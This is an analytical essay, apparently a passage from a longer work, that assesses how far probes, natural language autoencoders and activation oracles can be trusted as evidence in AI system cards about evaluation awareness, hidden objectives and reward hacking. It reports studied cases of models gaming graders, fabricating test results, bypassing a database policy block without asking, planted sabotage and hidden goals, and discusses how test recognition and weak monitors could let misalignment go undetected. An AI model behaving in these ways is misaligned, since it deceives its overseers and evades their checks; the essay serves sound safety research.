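Anthropic also built a linear probe for evaluation awareness and found it "somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated" with the judgments based on readouts. There are statistical reasons to expect a weak correlation even if both instruments work, so this result does not necessarily show a failure of convergent evidence.

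Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the underlying correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.30, or about 0.49. The observed correlation also falls when one of the judgments is rare. If the readout judgments are yes or no, with yes on 7.6% of turns, their correlation with a normally distributed probe score can't exceed about 0.54, even if the score ranks every aware turn above every unaware one.

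People can use these formulas to excuse almost any result if nobody measures the quantities in them. Anthropic reports neither the correlation nor the reliabilities. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.37, which is still low for two instruments that supposedly measure the same thing.

Another explanation is that they measure different things. The probe's positive examples contained explicit statements such as "this is a test", and its negative examples described the same situation without them. The probe may therefore detect such statements, and Anthropic had removed the transcripts that contained them.

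The choice of contrasting prompts strongly affects probes like this one. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting real use, producing 36 directions for each of ten small open models. The task text was identical throughout. Directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. On the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 for one pair of framings and −0.82 for another.

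Studies of these probes have also had problems with discriminant validity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported an AUROC of 0.816 for its probe, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on special characters. It concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation. But Noël points out that the test items in its dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real user requests. Comparing the probe with length and special characters separately did not control for the other differences in format. Noël found that directions carrying no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) moved content between formats and found that the probes no longer generalised.

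Anthropic nevertheless had more confidence in transcripts that both instruments flagged, and it published four of them, all among the top 5% of probe scores. Agreement is some evidence that a flag is right. Suppose a readout flag is right 36% of the time, as in the pessimistic case above, and the probe is twice as likely to flag an aware turn as an unaware one. If the instruments' errors are unrelated, a flag from both is right about 53% of the time, so nearly half of these flags would still be wrong.

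Some overlap would also occur by chance. If two unrelated instruments flagged 5% and 7.6% of turns, they would both flag the same turn about 38 times in every 10,000. Four examples are therefore weak evidence of convergence. Comparing the total number of joint flags with the number expected by chance would be much more informative.

Anthropic treated disagreement differently elsewhere in the card. During training, Mythos Preview deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed features for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suggested that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the feature. That explanation may well be correct, but if agreement counts in favour of a reading, disagreement has to count against it until someone tests the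 explanation, for example by training a probe for grader awareness.

### Models with a planted objective

Nobody knows for certain whether Mythos Preview suspected a test on a given turn. But researchers can create a known criterion by training a model to have a hidden objective, then check whether an auditor finds it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the program that grades responses during training. Their training documents described a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. Three of four teams of human auditors found the model's objective.

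Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same problem to an auditing agent with different sets of tools. With natural-language readouts and ordinary conversation, the agent could find the root cause without access to any training data. The readouts gave the agent something that conversation alone did not, which is useful incremental evidence. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the readouts added nothing when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, because it usually searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

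There are two reasons for caution about the success. First, the researchers had extended the grading rules so that an agent could win by finding internal evidence that the model connected its behaviour with reward-model bias. The change was reasonable because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it meant the instrument's output could help satisfy the criterion used to judge it. Second, the verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so it already contained information about the fictional study. Some of what it wrote may have come from that information rather than from the activation it was reading.

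One model is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator had to name the behaviour within ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a helper model that wrote varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals.

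Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that received the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

Individual successes can therefore be misleading. On one model that secretly opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the investigator's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while the helper model that wrote openings raised them to 15. The sparse autoencoder result would make a persuasive case study for a system card if it were reported without that comparison.

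Studies of planted behaviour also need benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two benign models. Two benign models are too few to establish a false-positive rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

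### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant behaviours through brief, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more thinly. Documents that describe the planted behaviour also give the model words for it, which especially helps instruments that output text.

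One reply is to plant the behaviour in several ways and report the results separately. AuditBench did this and found that success on the easier models didn't carry over to the harder ones. A developer who validated a tool only on models trained with documents would have been far too optimistic about it.

Another reply is that failing an easy test is still informative. If planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, an instrument that misses them deserves little trust when it finds nothing in a frontier model. This argument applies only when an instrument fails the test, though. It also assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find, which may be untrue where researchers have trained a model intensively to hide one.

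The most convincing reply is to study behaviour that nobody planted but whose causes researchers can check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI agent search ordinary transcripts for odd behaviour and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma seemed to make a coding error because of a function's misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which an experimenter can test by generating 30 new responses with the new names.

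Karvonen and colleagues gave agents a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of them did better than an agent that only read the transcript. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor, despite several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

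The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both, and the outputs almost never stated that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated and may have clearer representations. They also reasonably say that the tools' failure to help with simple, checkable causes is not encouraging for harder ones. Three of the four authors work at Anthropic and the research came out of its fellowship programme, so the criticism does not come from a competitor.

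### What the transcript already shows

Karvonen and colleagues observe that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript. Without that comparison, an internal reading's accuracy doesn't show how much it adds to a transcript reader's judgments. Suppose the transcript reader's judgments correlate 0.6 with the criterion, accounting for 36% of its variance (0.6²), and the internal reading correlates 0.5 with it. If the two predictors correlate 0.8 with each other, using both accounts for 36.1% of the variance, so the internal reading adds almost nothing. If they correlate only 0.2, using both accounts for 51%.

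Mythos Preview's published examples of unspoken awareness are open to this objection. In one, the model plays ShadowCart, a shopping assistant on a darknet market, and the user tries to buy weapons-grade uranium. The readout was "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Most people would conclude the same from reading the transcript. The model may also have recognised the test, or the verbalizer may have inferred it from an activation that mainly represented the uranium and the insistent user.

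Another example would be harder to recognise as a test from the transcript alone. A user asks a credit union's assistant to add a beneficiary to an account and drops subtle hints of suicidal intent, and the readout describes an assistant that someone is evaluating against a rubric. Anthropic could ask a model that sees only the text to rate how much each audit turn looks like a test, then compare its ratings with the readouts. The most interesting turns would be those that look ordinary to this model but whose readouts suggest that the target recognised a test. Anthropic could then make those scenarios more realistic and see whether the target's behaviour changed more than it did after similar rewrites of scenarios that neither method had flagged.

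In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals are suited to the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. A baseline of this kind would help answer that question for each finding. It would take little extra work, because Anthropic already has language models grading the same transcripts.

### Reward hacking

In many coding tasks, researchers can check directly whether a model cheated. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Bergen and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report cheating in 50–96% of runs across three capable open models and three agentic benchmarks. They found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference in mean activations between simple synthetic code examples. The direction also responds to ordinary web text about gaming a measure, including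 a passage on computers designed to do well on speed tests. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal catch hacks that language models miss when they read the hacking model's written reasoning.

To say that the probe catches hacks the transcript reader misses is to claim incremental validity. This claim matters because some models now write down less of their reasoning and others have tampered with their transcripts. But almost any second monitor will catch a few cases that the first one misses, so assessing the claim also requires knowing how many hacks the transcript reader caught and the probe missed, with both set to raise the same number of false alarms on honest runs.

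Researchers also need to choose the criterion for testing a probe carefully. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes copying a solution from memory, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. Researchers can check copying against the published solution. Recognising an evaluation isn't cheating in itself, and someone usually has to judge it from the transcript. If the labels come from the transcript, a probe's agreement with them can't show that it detects more than a careful reader would.

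Training models on known proportions of reward hacking provides only partial evidence that a monitor detects it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned models on data with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% examples of reward hacking, and compared an activation monitor with GPT-4o's judgments of the outputs. This is a good known-groups test, because the monitor's average score should rise with the percentage. But the percentage describes the training data, and a model trained on 50% reward hacking examples doesn't necessarily reward hack in any particular response.

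A deliberate loophole gives a cleaner criterion because each response has a true label. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained models in environments with a known loophole and compared probes with language-model judges. The judges had a general description of reward hacking but weren't told about the loophole. The main probes had been trained on other datasets, so the comparison was a fair test of whether they generalised. The loophole is artificial, but the model discovers for itself how to exploit it, so the cheating is closer to natural behaviour than a habit taught by example.

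Its probes used a threshold that flagged 5% of honest examples in a validation set. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how common cheating is. If half of all runs involve cheating and a probe catches 90% of them, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of runs involve cheating, about 15% of the same probe's flags are correct. Results from benchmarks where models cheat in most runs are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a developer would face in ordinary use. A system card that reports such a probe should give its error rate on honest work of the kind the model will actually do.

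## Plain-language readings of activations

Anthropic's main white-box tool is now the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few short snippets of English. The internal findings in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from these autoencoders. Errors in these descriptions are much harder to count than a reward-hacking probe's errors, because the probe returns a score and someone can check whether the model cheated.

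### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation from one layer, in the place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes four or five snippets about it. The activation reconstructor then reads the snippets and tries to rebuild the activation without having seen it. Training pushes both parts to reduce the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

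error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, report its success as the fraction of variance explained. For example, if the rebuilt activations have an average error of 3, and always guessing the average activation gives an error of 10, the fraction is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

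An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the matching activations, then penalized it for departing from that style. In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

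The readings sound like reports of thoughts partly because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the first examples that way. It used the text, without access to any activations, to write guesses about what another model might be processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Why a false description can work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves point out that the training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their main objection on this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can pick out an activation without correctly saying what the activation does. Their example is a reading that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to locate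 the activation.

Suppose the activation is (4, 1.1). Given only "apologetic words", the reconstructor returns (4, 0.5), a squared error of 0.36. If the explanation also says "the model is softening bad news", the reconstructor returns (4, 1.0). If it instead adds "the model is guessing the reader's social class", the reconstructor returns (4, 1.2). Both additions reduce the error to 0.01, so training would reward the true one and the false one equally, and would reward either more than "apologetic words" alone.

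Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from readings and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims about the text did more damage than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But false claims on a related subject mattered more than false claims on an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness rather than truth. They also point out that the rate of false claims about the text stayed much the same throughout training, although an objective that favoured truth should have reduced it. Both trends in the deletion experiment were noisy, and nobody has run it on claims about what the model was thinking.

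A single reading can mix both types of claim, so an overall reconstruction score doesn't help much in deciding which parts to believe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since their training doesn't reward correct labels either. But a researcher who doubts a feature's label can check it against the texts that activate the feature. With a verbalizer, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which words.

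### What the tests found

The readings are more accurate about themes than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one reading identified the subject correctly but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes and repeated claims. This is sensible advice for claims about the text, where they tested it. When the claims are about the model's thoughts, however, a theme might recur only because the verbalizer tends to produce it.

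They also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores improved during training on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for readings of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers expect that a language model given the original text would do well on all of these tests. The scores are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they don't show that reading activations adds anything to reading the text.

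They found little sign that the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the readings, shuffling their order or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, though the readings may still be false.

The best evidence comes from a case where a reading led to a testable guess. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one transcript where it replied in Russian, the readings referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

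The reconstructor also makes causal tests easy to run. Researchers edit a reading, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and steer the model with the difference. In one example, Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Steering with a reading edited to refer to a mouse changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the reading and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. They concluded that the reading had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation, that the steering vector simply carries the content of the edit and the model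 responds as if it had read in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The experiment can't rule this out. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The steering test of evaluation awareness has a related problem, because it mainly shows that the verbalizer can report something the researchers put into the activations. Adding a vector for being tested made the readings mention tests more often, and subtracting it made them mention tests less often. The researchers made these changes at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads.

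Rewriting evaluations to be more realistic avoids this problem, and it also tended to lower measured awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the rewriting in the same way. Researchers could answer this objection by collecting real messages that look like benchmarks, such as a multiple-choice question that a student pastes in from an old exam. If the readings of these messages mention a test, researchers would need to check whether they describe the student's exam or a test of the model.

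The measured rate also depends on an arbitrary rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the reading at any one of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. If 0.1% of readings did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. If 1% did, it would wrongly flag 39%. Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and the model's outputs contained no stated suspicion on seven of those ten.

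In their auditing benchmark, readings helped an agent find the root cause of a planted objective, but the choice of layer mattered a great deal. Readings from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Readings from two-thirds of the way through, the layer the researchers used in their main evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not the idea connecting them, so an auditor who read only that layer could easily have missed the root cause. The readings didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

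Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the method as one that "does speak for itself". The research paper more cautiously treats readings as a source of hypotheses and recommends checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice but argue that it works best for the claims that least need checking. Researchers can check a claim about rhyming or training data, but they have no independent record of whether a production model suspects a test or has a hidden goal.

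Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people's explanations of themselves. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. These explanations sounded much like ordinary ones, and the researchers could tell that the explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

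### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is also a language model that takes in activations, but it answers a question instead of writing an open description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on several tasks, including answering questions with known answers and reconstructing the text around an activation. They then tried an oracle on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model had to help the user guess the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the model's goal and the word.

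Oracles are convenient when an investigator knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A verbalizer is not given a question, so if its output mentions that a model represents the user as Russian, that is better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked about it directly.

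Both tools can also get the right answer by recovering the surrounding text from an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a text-inversion confound, in which an oracle reconstructs the text and answers from it, just as someone reading the transcript would. Autoencoder readings sometimes quote whole sentences from the context. The Taboo result would be most convincing at a token before the model has given any hints, because after a few hints someone reading the transcript could guess the word too.

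In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo-trained version and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tried. Text inversion is a less plausible explanation for this result, because subtraction should remove much of what the two models share, including their representation of the text.

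Their study also bears on whether an autoencoder for one version of a model works on another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw autoencoders transfer well between versions of Claude but hadn't studied this carefully.

### From flagged transcripts to published findings

In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes a pipeline that it had already used for Claude Mythos 5. Automated monitors flag transcripts in which the model's behaviour looks concerning. A Claude investigator examines each flagged transcript with a natural language autoencoder, looking for places where the readings contradict the model's stated reasoning or go beyond it. Claude then groups the findings into patterns, which people review.

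For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added a five-point rating of how much each reading reveals about the model's motives. All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot, not the released model. Anthropic listed ten patterns and judged that none pointed to a significant misalignment concern.

This is a reasonable way to find behaviour worth investigating, but it also tends to pick out the verbalizer's mistakes. Suppose the investigator reads 1,000 descriptions, of which 990 match the transcript, two reveal something the model really left unsaid, and eight are invented. The investigator flags only the last ten, because the other 990 give it nothing to report. Eight of its ten findings are then wrong, although more than 99% of the descriptions were accurate. Neither card's white-box section gives the number of transcripts examined, the size of each group or the results for ordinary transcripts,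 so readers can't estimate the real proportion of wrong findings.

In one Opus 5 example, an expense audit, the model noticed that two policy rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the readings included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report double-counted the receipt without a note. The reading suggests a motive for the omission, but the model may have forgotten the note. To test which explanation is right, Anthropic could rerun the task many times, steer some runs away from the grader representation and others in unrelated directions, and compare how often the note appears.

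In another example, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a production database. The model considered working around the block or leaving the job to the user, then worked around it without asking. The readings from just before it did so suggested that it believed the user had already approved. But the readings may instead have described what the model expected to come next, since the verbalizer was first trained on lists of what would help predict the rest of a text. A user's approval is a likely continuation after an assistant offers two options.

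Anthropic was more cautious about readings that mentioned "self-preservation" when Opus 5 was writing notes for its future sessions. It pointed out that the readings described the document in the third person and didn't express a wish to survive.

### Did Mythos 5.1 know it was making things up?

The clearest example in the Mythos 5.1 card comes from a pattern Anthropic calls "fabrication awareness". The model was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game and had no tool for running code. It produced two strategies and reported, "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run nothing. According to the readings at those tokens, no run had taken place, and the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

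These readings claim both that the model never ran the simulation and that it represented its own sentence as an invention while writing it. The transcript confirms the first claim but can't confirm or refute the second. The first being true doesn't make the second much more likely, because a verbalizer could infer both from an activation that represents only a chat without tools and a claim to have test results.

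Two simple experiments would rule out some of the alternatives. Anthropic could give the model a code tool, let it run the simulation, and take readings on the same sentence. Anthropic could also have a user paste in the original exchange as someone else's work, and take readings while the model reads it.

| Explanation | After a real run | When a user pastes the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew that it was inventing its own result | No mention of invention | The mention weakens, or refers to someone else |
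| The model recognises made-up results, whoever wrote them | No mention of invention | The mention remains |
| The verbalizer works out from the context that the result is made up | No mention of invention | The mention remains |
| The verbalizer tends to call any reported test results made up | The mention remains | The mention remains |

These experiments can't show whether the model or the verbalizer drew the conclusion. To find out, researchers could use cases where the model has all the relevant facts but demonstrably fails to combine them, such as puzzles it gets wrong. If the readings still contain the right answer, the verbalizer must sometimes be doing the reasoning.

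Researchers could also train a linear probe to separate real results from invented ones and test it on new types of task. A linear probe has far less capacity to reason than a language model, so success would suggest that the activation already contains the distinction. They could then remove the probe's direction from the activations and ask the model whether it ran the simulation, to test whether the model uses that direction. If its answers changed more than they did after removing unrelated directions, "the model knew" would be a much more reasonable description.

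Anthropic already has some transcripts that could serve as a criterion for the readings. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a claim was false and then asserted it anyway because it seemed low-harm. Examples included claims that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Anthropic could compare how often the readings mention falsehood when the model writes these claims and when it writes true ones. Because the model's written reasoning would also affect the activations, success would show only that the readings work in an easy case.

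### Counting thoughts about graders and tests

The card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives rates as well as examples. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some whose prompts never mentioned grading, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader. In about 0.5%, the model seemed to be adapting its work to exploit a grader. A separate review of training transcripts found that in about 0.1% of episodes, the model wrote down ideas for satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task.

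The 0.1% is better compared with the 0.5% than with the 5%, which includes harmless awareness that someone might check the work. Using the 5% would suggest that the model left 98% of such thoughts unstated. Anthropic notes that the 0.5% also includes some benign cases and depends on the prompt.

A small error would matter at rates this low. If the true rate were 0.1% and the method wrongly flagged 0.4% of the other episodes, it would report about 0.5%, and the apparent gap between thought and writing would come entirely from those errors. The real rate could also be higher, because Anthropic read only a fraction of the tokens in each episode. All these figures describe the model during training, not the finished version. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour and called the hints of grader reasoning and evaluation awareness "trends worth watching". Anthropic again found significant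 rates of both in Mythos 5, and the model didn't always put them into words.

Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 seem to conflict. In audits, a judge model scored 43% of transcripts at 6 or higher for evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The definitions could account for much of this difference. A passing thought is enough to count towards the 96%, but a transcript has to reach a cut-off to count towards the 43%. If a model never considered a test in 4 of 100 transcripts, wondered about it briefly in 53 and dwelt on it in 43, both percentages would be correct for the same transcripts. But the tests also differed, so nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Publishing the full distribution of the judge's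 scores would help.

The institute's earlier results for Opus 5, which Anthropic printed in that model's card, show that even for one model the result depends heavily on the question asked. Opus 5 seldom mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted, doing so in 9.8% of runs in which it was free to act as it chose and in 2.8% of runs that continued earlier sabotage. But when the institute asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, presented in pairs, it was right 95% of the time.

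The institute attributed how rarely models mentioned a test mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic. The rise from 9.8% for Opus 5 to 96% for Mythos 5.2 can therefore be attributed to a change in the models alone only if the institute ran both on the same scenarios and counted the same thing.

### When Claude reads Claude

Claude models are involved at almost every step of this work. Opus 4.5 wrote the verbalizer's first training examples, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, and other Claude models investigate the transcripts and group the findings. Agreement between these models may therefore reflect shared assumptions. For example, if Claude models tend to infer a grader from any mention of scores, that tendency would lead the verbalizer to write a reading about a grader and a Claude investigator to find the reading plausible.

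In one check by Anthropic, two of the researchers on the autoencoder paper graded 186 readings by hand for evaluation awareness and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader judges the readings as people do, though it doesn't show that the readings describe the activations correctly.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 favours its own model family. It asked the model to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it that either Claude or another developer's model had written them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by 0.1 points out of 10. This bias is very small, although Anthropic described it as the first clear one since Claude Opus 4.7. But the test changes only the stated author. If Claude misreads a certain kind of behaviour, it will do so under either name, and the scores will not differ.

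People review the final groups of findings, but only after Claude has selected the passages they see. Outsiders can study the method on open models, because Anthropic released the training code and several trained autoencoders, but they can't repeat the analyses in the system cards without Claude's activations.

Anthropic could test the investigator directly with a placebo. It could secretly replace the readings for some transcripts with readings from other, similar transcripts, and count how many hidden thoughts the investigator reports in each set. It could also repeat the test with an investigator from another developer. If the swapped readings produced nearly as many findings as the real ones, most of the findings would come from the investigator's skill at making up a story.

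## Consequences: what follows when a decision rests on the reading

If a Claude investigator gives a made-up account of a transcript, the harm depends on what people do next. A researcher who checks the account against the transcript loses a few minutes, but an executive who approves a release because the investigator found nothing may be making a far more serious mistake.

### Are consequences part of validity?

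Testing experts have long disagreed about whether the effects of using a test bear on its validity. Messick thought they did, because he defined validity to cover the actions people take based on a score as well as its interpretation. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard defended this position in 1997. In Shepard's view, a school that uses a readiness test to keep children out of kindergarten has to show both that the scores predict who would struggle and that waiting helps those children.

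James Popham, another education researcher, replied the same year that "validity" should cover only the accuracy of the inferences people draw from test scores, not the consequences of using the tests. On this view, a thermometer that correctly shows a fever is no less accurate if the doctor prescribes the wrong drug. Popham agreed that people who make and use tests should look for harm, but feared that a wider meaning of "validity" would confuse the teachers and officials who have to use the word.

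Most people on both sides can accept a narrower rule, which Messick also stated, that a bad effect counts against validity when it comes from a flaw in the measure. If poor readers lose places on a course because a history test uses difficult wording, the harm is evidence against the test. But a fair test may show that one school taught less history than another, and that result doesn't count against the test's validity even if it is unwelcome.

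The same rule applies to release decisions. Suppose a company tests a coding agent with a deception probe and releases it, and the agent then hides failed tests from customers. If the probe's score stayed low in every pre-release test because its training examples included false statements but no omissions, the harm counts against the probe. If the probe flagged the behaviour and executives released the agent anyway, the harm doesn't count against the probe.

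The case is harder to judge if the probe is right that the agent deceives nobody, but the agent openly deletes a customer's database. Popham would presumably call the reading valid and the decision bad. Kane would look for the missing step in the company's argument, which went from "not deceptive" to "safe enough to release" without evidence about recklessness.

Claude Mythos Preview came close to this case. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the main concern was that the model sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles. It usually did so openly, so even a perfect deception probe would have missed most of the known problem. Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions.

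### Internal findings in the April verdict

Anthropic published this update alongside the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April and concluded that the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions was very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic argued that the model probably wouldn't attempt such actions, and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did. Findings from inside the model mostly support the first claim.

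| Premise | Evidence from internals | Weight Anthropic gives it | If that evidence failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models had no dangerous hidden goals | A "limited amount" of white-box investigation | Further reassurance, after the lack of warning signs in use and the models' limited ability to hide such goals | Little would change |
| The model's recognition of tests didn't hide misalignment | Steering away from representations of being tested | "Some evidence", second to data from staff use | Audits of extreme situations would lose much of their support |
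| Anthropic would catch a successor whose training data Mythos Preview had poisoned | Expected progress in comparing the internals of different models | Part of a weak mitigating factor | The argument would rest more on the model's lack of motive and on data review |

The last premise relies on research that Anthropic hadn't finished, which is unusual evidence about a present risk. Anthropic gave it little weight, and a poisoned successor would indeed face future checks as well as present ones.

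Internal evidence matters most for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's main protection against a model that behaves well only in tests is data from its staff's real work with Mythos Preview. That work rarely includes extreme or hostile situations, so Anthropic covers those with staged audits. It uses the steering experiments to argue that the model's good behaviour in the audits wasn't just a result of recognising them. But it admits it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal this kind of misalignment. It also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits, where the model worked with real tools and sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code.

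The steering result sounds more reassuring in the overall assessment than in the system card. In the system card, steering increased cooperation with misuse and had "limited" effects on deception. In the overall assessment, Anthropic writes that steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". Leaving out cooperation with misuse is defensible, because the update covers only harm that the model causes on its own initiative. But a limited effect on deception isn't the same as no effect, and an executive who read only the overall assessment wouldn't learn that steering had made anything worse.

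If later work showed that steering hadn't stopped the model from recognising tests, the effect on the verdict would differ across the six ways the update considers in which the model could cause serious harm. For frequent, low-level sabotage of safety research, the failure would matter little because Anthropic relies largely on researchers noticing poor work. For backdoors hidden in code, Anthropic also cites honeypot tests, which give a model an apparently safe opportunity to misbehave. Mythos Preview didn't act in a competent, consistently subtle way in those tests, but a model that had recognised them might have produced the same result.

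Anthropic rates three mitigating factors for backdoors as moderate: the model's likely lack of motive, monitoring, and general security. Downgrading lack of motive to weak probably wouldn't change the "very low" rating, but the argument would then depend much more on catching an attempt than on the model never making one. Anthropic gives no rule for combining the factors, so readers can't determine the effect more precisely.

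### The August report

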